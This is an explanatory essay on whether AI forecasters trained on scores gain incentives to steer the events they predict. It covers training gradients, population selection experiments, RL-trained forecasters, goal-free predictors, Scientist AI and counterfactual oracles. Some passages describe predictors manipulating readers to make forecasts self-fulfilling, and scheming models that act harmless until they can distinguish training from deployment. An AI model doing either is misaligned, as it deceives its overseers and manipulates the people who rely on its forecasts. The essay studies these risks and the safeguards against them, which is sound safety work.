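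A training score determines how the software changes a model, but that doesn't mean the model wants a high score, or wants anything. In *Instrumentality makes agents agenty*, porby points out that one could write a utility function that fits a language model's behaviour, and could even train an equivalent model by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model's actions. Calling the result an agent with goals would still be misleading.

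*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and others, counts a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. The paper says that a classifier trained on the logarithmic score has no goal by this test, but that one trained with double weight on one class has a preference. The second claim is doubtful, because the weight biases the model's reports without giving it a reason to prefer that class. If a pass has double weight, a model whose evidence supports a 0.6 probability of a pass will report 0.75, but it can still get a perfect score from a certain pass or a certain failure. The test also misses a forecaster that pushes a vote towards whichever result is easier to make certain, since that forecaster prefers neither result. The paper does warn elsewhere that an AI maximizing its long-term accuracy might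 try to make the world more predictable.

### What an ordinary gradient leaves out

Now suppose a small model publishes forecasts of many town votes and learns from each result. The base chance is always 0.6 and the model's influence is 0.5. It currently reports 0.7, so the measures pass 65% of the time. After each vote, the software calculates how the Brier score would have changed if the report had been slightly higher and the result had been the same. This slope, or gradient, is 2(x − r):

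- after a pass, it is 2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.6, which pushes the report up
- after a failure, it is 2 × (0 − 0.7) = −1.4, which pushes the report down

The average slope is 0.65 × 0.6 − 0.35 × 1.4 = −0.1, so the report drifts down. In general, the average slope is 2(q − r), where r is the report and q is the chance it induces, so it is zero only when the two are equal. In this example, the drift stops at 0.6, the only stable report.

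But a higher report also makes a pass more likely. This adds the influence multiplied by the gap between the two scores, or 0.5 × (2 × 0.7 − 1) = 0.2, to the slope of −0.1. The true slope of the expected score is therefore +0.1, and a forecaster that followed it would raise its report all the way to 1.

The software leaves out the second effect because the vote happens outside its calculation, and it receives only a 0 or a 1. If developers instead trained the model against a simulated town and let the gradient pass through the simulated voters, the gradient would include the missing term.

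With enough data on its own forecasts, the model might still learn exactly how readers respond to them. Gradient training would then reward it for using what it learned to find an accurate report, but not for choosing a report that makes the vote less close.

### Learning from the scores that followed

Reinforcement learning often uses a different update, called a policy gradient. The model tries various reports at random, and the software makes a report more likely if a good score followed it. Suppose our model reports 0.6 in some towns and 0.7 in others. The average score is −0.24 after 0.6 and −0.23 after 0.7, so training makes 0.7 more likely. This works without a theory of how voters respond, because the scores already reflect their response.

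Policy-gradient training and ordinary gradient training on the Brier score agree when a model's answers don't influence which option is right. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a scheme in which a model picks one option at random, according to its own probabilities. Its reward is 1 minus that option's probability if the option is right, and 0 minus that probability if it is wrong. On average, the policy gradient is exactly half the ordinary gradient of the Brier score. The proof assumes that the pick doesn't affect which option is right. If picking an option helps to make it right, the policy gradient includes that effect and the two gradients no longer match.

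A program that keeps a running average of the score for each possible report, and publishes the report with the best average, also ends up favouring 0.7 over 0.6. A developer who releases two versions of a model in different towns and keeps the one with the better record ends up with the same preference, even if ordinary gradients trained both versions. But each version must forecast about 460 votes before the standard error of the difference between their average scores falls to 0.01, the size of the gain.

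### Experiments with hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed on very small learners that adding selection can change behaviour while the score stays the same. In its simplest task, a learner predicts two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number is exactly zero in the next round. This prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but removes all uncertainty about the other number in the next.

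Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to inflate the prediction. A learner that happened to predict above 0.5 had an easier task and therefore a better record, so the selection step copied it.

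In a second task, each learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but always cooperating averages 0 points per round and always defecting averages −0.5. The researchers counted only the current round's score in training, and the learners trained by a plain policy gradient defected, as intended. A policy gradient therefore reinforces a report for its effect on its own score, but for its effect on later scores only if the developers count those too.

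Adding population-based training again changed the result, and many learners cooperated. This happened even when selection followed every round, before a learner could benefit from cooperating in that round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was acting on a correlation between a learner's choices in successive rounds. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it is already receiving the benefit.

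The same correlation misled learners that kept a running estimate of each action's value. In three of five runs, they continued to cooperate 80–90% of the time because their estimates mostly reflected the rewards for repeated cooperation and repeated defection.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated learners through copies of the environment, so that a different learner benefited from each sacrifice. This brought results on both tasks close to normal, although populations of ten with selection after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

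Rotation did not work well in their most realistic test, a simulated news service. In the simulation, showing readers an article increases their interest in its topic, and readers who dislike what they see tend to leave. With 20 recommenders and selection every ten steps, predictions became accurate sooner and readers' interests changed faster and further. The readership usually shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. Because the researchers built these reactions into the simulation, the result is evidence that selection can exploit them, but not of how much real news services change their readers.

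### Forecasters trained by reinforcement learning

Since 2025, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train language models to forecast. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains a 14-billion-parameter model, rewarding it with the Brier score of the probability it states. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains a smaller model on about 50,000 forecasting questions, plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had resolved in 2024. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains an agent to maximize its total score over forecasts of the same event on several dates. It also proves that with a strictly proper score, the best policy is to report on each date the probability supported by the documents available by then.

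These methods would reward a model for influencing the outcome if it could, but the training questions are about past events, which no answer can change. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes the more pressing problem that old questions may also appear in the pretraining data, in which case the model may remember the answer instead of forecasting it.

Some of the rewards would become risky if the answers influenced the outcomes. For questions that call for a written answer, such as a name, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* combines a Brier score for confidence with an extra point for a correct answer, because the model otherwise tended to answer "Unknown" to hard questions. The extra point encourages the model to give its most likely answer about past events, but if readers could affect the event, it would encourage answers that come true because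 the model gave them.

In *FutureWorld* (2026), agents search the web, forecast events that have not happened yet, and receive the Brier score once the results are in. The researchers trained a model this way for eight consecutive days. Even when a question is still open, a forecast can influence the outcome only if somebody reads it and acts on it before the event.

Even if people did act on the forecasts, the training method, GRPO, would hide most of the reward for steering. GRPO draws several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. In *FutureWorld*, all the answers to one question face the same outcome. Suppose a model with an influence of 0.5 produces the answers 0.6 and 0.7, and a newspaper prints one of them at random. If the measure passes, 0.7 scores better by 0.07. If it fails, 0.6 scores better by 0.13. The measure passes 60% of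 the time when the newspaper prints 0.6 and 65% when it prints 0.7, so 0.6 comes out ahead by 0.005 on average. If each answer were instead printed before its own separate vote, 0.7 would come out ahead by 0.01. Subtracting the group's average removes the unpredictability that the answers share, much as paying a forecaster the difference between its score and a rival's does.

However, GRPO can introduce a different error because its original version also divides by the spread of the group's scores. With two answers in the group, a report of 0.7 then gains as much from a pass as it loses from a failure, and passes are more common. Training therefore pushes reports towards certainty even when the model has no influence on the outcome.

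If a company published one forecast per event and trained a predictor on that record, different forecasts would no longer be scored against the same outcome, so the predictor could learn to take its own influence into account. Weak influence would still be hard to learn from scores alone, because the small gain would be difficult to distinguish from chance.

A forecaster has a much stronger incentive to influence the outcome when it is rewarded for the total score of several forecasts. Suppose it reports on the bond measure on ten dates, only the first report sways voters, and the later reports are accurate. With an influence of 0.1, a forecaster rewarded for the first report alone would report 0.6125. If it is rewarded for the total, its best first report is about 0.74, because a more lopsided vote also improves the nine later scores. The total reward in *AlphaBet* is harmless on resolved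 questions, but it would create this incentive if the agent's forecasts were public and people acted on them.

### The case for predictors without goals

Some researchers think a predictor need not have goals about outcomes, however capable it becomes. porby calls such a system "goal agnostic" and gives two conditions. The first is that the system has no unconditional preferences about the world outside it, so its utility function ranks only pairs of input and output, not outcomes. The second is that a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being that of a dangerous agent pursuing its own goals.

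porby's reason for expecting training to produce such systems is that prediction covers so many different things. Imagine a model that learns to predict two players, one of ordinary chess and one of antichess, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. If the antichess player's aims leak into the model's predictions of ordinary chess, those predictions get worse and training weakens the leak. Now add every other game, then novels, computer programs and laboratory records. Hardly any preference about the world could improve predictions in all of them, so preferences survive only as part of predicting some particular character. In *Implied "utilities" of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, porby contrasts this with a reward that arrives only at the end of a long task, which leaves a model free to develop all sorts of intermediate aims.

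A model without goals can still predict people who have them. A commenter on that post imagined a model imitating ten clever people talking a thousand times faster than real people, with internet access and instructions to do harm. porby agreed that the danger is real and described goal-free prediction as necessary but not sufficient for one route to safety.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose Scientist AI, a design intended to stop a predictor from taking its own influence into account. Its Predictor learns from a fixed set of data in which most text appears as a record that somebody said something, so it has to explain people's aims rather than adopt them. The training is "consequence-invariant", meaning nothing in it rewards a version of the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement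 learning on deployed forecasts and choosing between saved versions by their accuracy in use. That kind of selection between versions changed the learners' behaviour in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues.

Later events may be used to train a new model. In the bond example, a series of models retrained this way would still settle at the stable report of 0.6.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of consequence-invariance, which requires that swapping futures the evidence does not distinguish leave the training unchanged. They illustrate it with a point that moves left or right along a line, where any forecast probability between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes the actual probability of the move. A Predictor that treats left and right alike cannot steer the point towards a spot five steps to the right. As they acknowledge, it could still steer the point towards the centre. It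 could also push the point outwards from either side by always giving "away from the centre" a probability of 0.75, which makes each move as predictable as possible. Other symmetries might exclude that behaviour, but left-right symmetry alone does not, because making moves predictable favours neither side. The ban on learning from deployed results seems to do more to prevent such steering.

A model might still develop goals by accident, and Bengio and colleagues offer a bound on that risk. The bound multiplies two quantities. The first is the share of dangerous Predictors among all those with the same training loss, taken at the loss where that share is highest. The second is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were one in a million and training could multiply it by at most 100, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in 10,000.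 They argue that both quantities are small but do not measure them. The bound also concerns serious harms that require large or coordinated errors, so it gives little assurance against a forecaster that exaggerates by a few points.

*AI Safety* (2026) concludes that the design removes the Predictor's incentives to manipulate people or acquire influence. That seems right for incentives that come directly from the training signal, but a model can also learn things that training does not specifically reward.

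### What training leaves open

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes discuss oracles, which are AIs that only answer questions. They argue that if an oracle's training data contain no case in which an answer affected the outcome, the data cannot determine what it will do when its answers start to matter. It might report the probability it estimates, or it might search for the report with the highest expected score. Both methods give identical answers on the training data, and so get identical scores, and they differ only once the answers influence the outcome.

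They call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores every connection between its answer and the world, and they consider this the safest kind. They doubt that it will arise by default and know of no training method that makes it more likely. But they also give a reason to expect something close to a consequence-blind oracle. Both models in the example have to estimate probabilities, and the second also has to compute what to report. This extra step never improves the score in training, so the simpler model, which reports its estimate directly, has an advantage.

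Simplicity does not determine every forecast. If forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 for the bank run would both be self-fulfilling, honesty gives an oracle no reason to prefer either. porby concedes that a predictor has some freedom when predicting the effects of its own predictions, but expects the rest of the prompt to narrow it down. That is plausible for an ordinary conversation, but it is hard to see what in a neutral request for the probability of a bank run would favour 0.1 over 0.9.

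A bolder argument is that capable predictors will tend to pursue outcomes in the world. To predict difficult things, a model has to choose what to attend to and which calculations to run, and training shapes all these choices to improve accuracy. Once the model can also improve its accuracy by changing the world, its habits would naturally extend to doing so. It would not need to have practised this in training, because a sufficiently general model could identify the opportunity when it arose.

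The main reply is that training has to build such a model gradually. An early version would sometimes misclassify training as deployment and distort a prediction to gain influence it did not have. The distortion would make its predictions less accurate, so training would weaken the tendency. A model that predicts well in training and crashes everywhere else would also have a perfect training record, but nobody expects training to produce one for that reason.

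Defenders of the bolder argument answer that a scheming model would behave exactly like a harmless one until it was capable enough to tell the difference, so training would have nothing to correct. In porby's account of how this might happen, a general-purpose problem-solver develops inside the model, training comes to rely on it for many predictions, and its aim then changes too quickly for training to reverse. He thinks each step is unlikely. Bengio and colleagues also admit they cannot rule out an inner optimizer whose reasoning never shows in words.

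For pretraining alone, those who think trained predictors have no goals have the better argument. A predictor that seeks particular consequences could score as well in training as one that simply reports honestly, but that only makes it possible, not likely, and honest reporting is simpler. The argument is much weaker for models that are later trained with reinforcement learning on long tasks. porby himself says that rewarding a model for the number of correct predictions in a whole episode would allow it to develop a desire to predict well, and with it a motive to make events easier to predict. Both sides argue mostly from how training ought to work, and porby has called for experiments.

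### Hiding the answer from its readers

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a counterfactual oracle as a way around the dispute. It is scored only when nobody reads its answer. In the version Rubi and Johannes describe, the software hides a small random fraction of the answers until the predicted events are over and trains the oracle only on those, while people read and use the rest.

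Suppose the software hides 1% of the answers. The oracle's expected Brier score for a question about the bond measure is then

0.01 × [−(r − p)² − p(1 − p)]

where p is the chance of a pass when nobody sees the forecast. The influence, a, does not appear. The best report is therefore p, even for an oracle that wants the highest possible score and understands its readers perfectly, and even if the developers use policy gradients.

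With this protection, the oracle can learn from only about one in every hundred questions it answers. Its answers also describe a world in which nobody receives them. If a run on the bank has a 0.3 chance when the newspaper prints nothing, the oracle forecasts 0.3, but with the response curve used earlier, printing that number lowers the chance to about 0.25. Such a forecast is sometimes what people need. In the stylized epidemic where no published forecast could be accurate, the oracle would predict that many infections are certain. Officials would impose distancing and the forecast would prove false, but it would have correctly described what would happen if they did nothing.

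The content of a hidden answer can also reach people through similar answers, because people who care about a question tend to ask it again in other words. When the software hides one of ten similar answers, people have very probably read most of the other nine, so the hidden answer is scored against a vote that the oracle has already influenced.

Other oracles cause the same problem. Suppose two companies each have a counterfactual oracle, and each oracle assumes that people will read only the other one's forecast. If both give the same answer, it must be a fixed point, so in the bank example they could agree on 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle predicting a world with no oracles would avoid this problem, but nobody can observe such a world to collect training data.

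Hiding some answers from people does not help if the oracle maximizes its total score over many questions, because it could distort the answers people do read so that it gets easier questions later.

Bengio and colleagues propose handling self-fulfilling forecasts without hiding anything. Their Predictor would estimate what would happen if people received each possible answer, and a separate program would look for an answer that matches the outcome it would produce. If several answers match, the program would choose among them using written rules that people can inspect. If none do, it would pick the one that comes closest. In the bank example, if the rule were to choose the safer of two accurate forecasts, the program would publish 0.1 instead of 0.9. The forecast would still influence the depositors, but in a direction that people had chosen.
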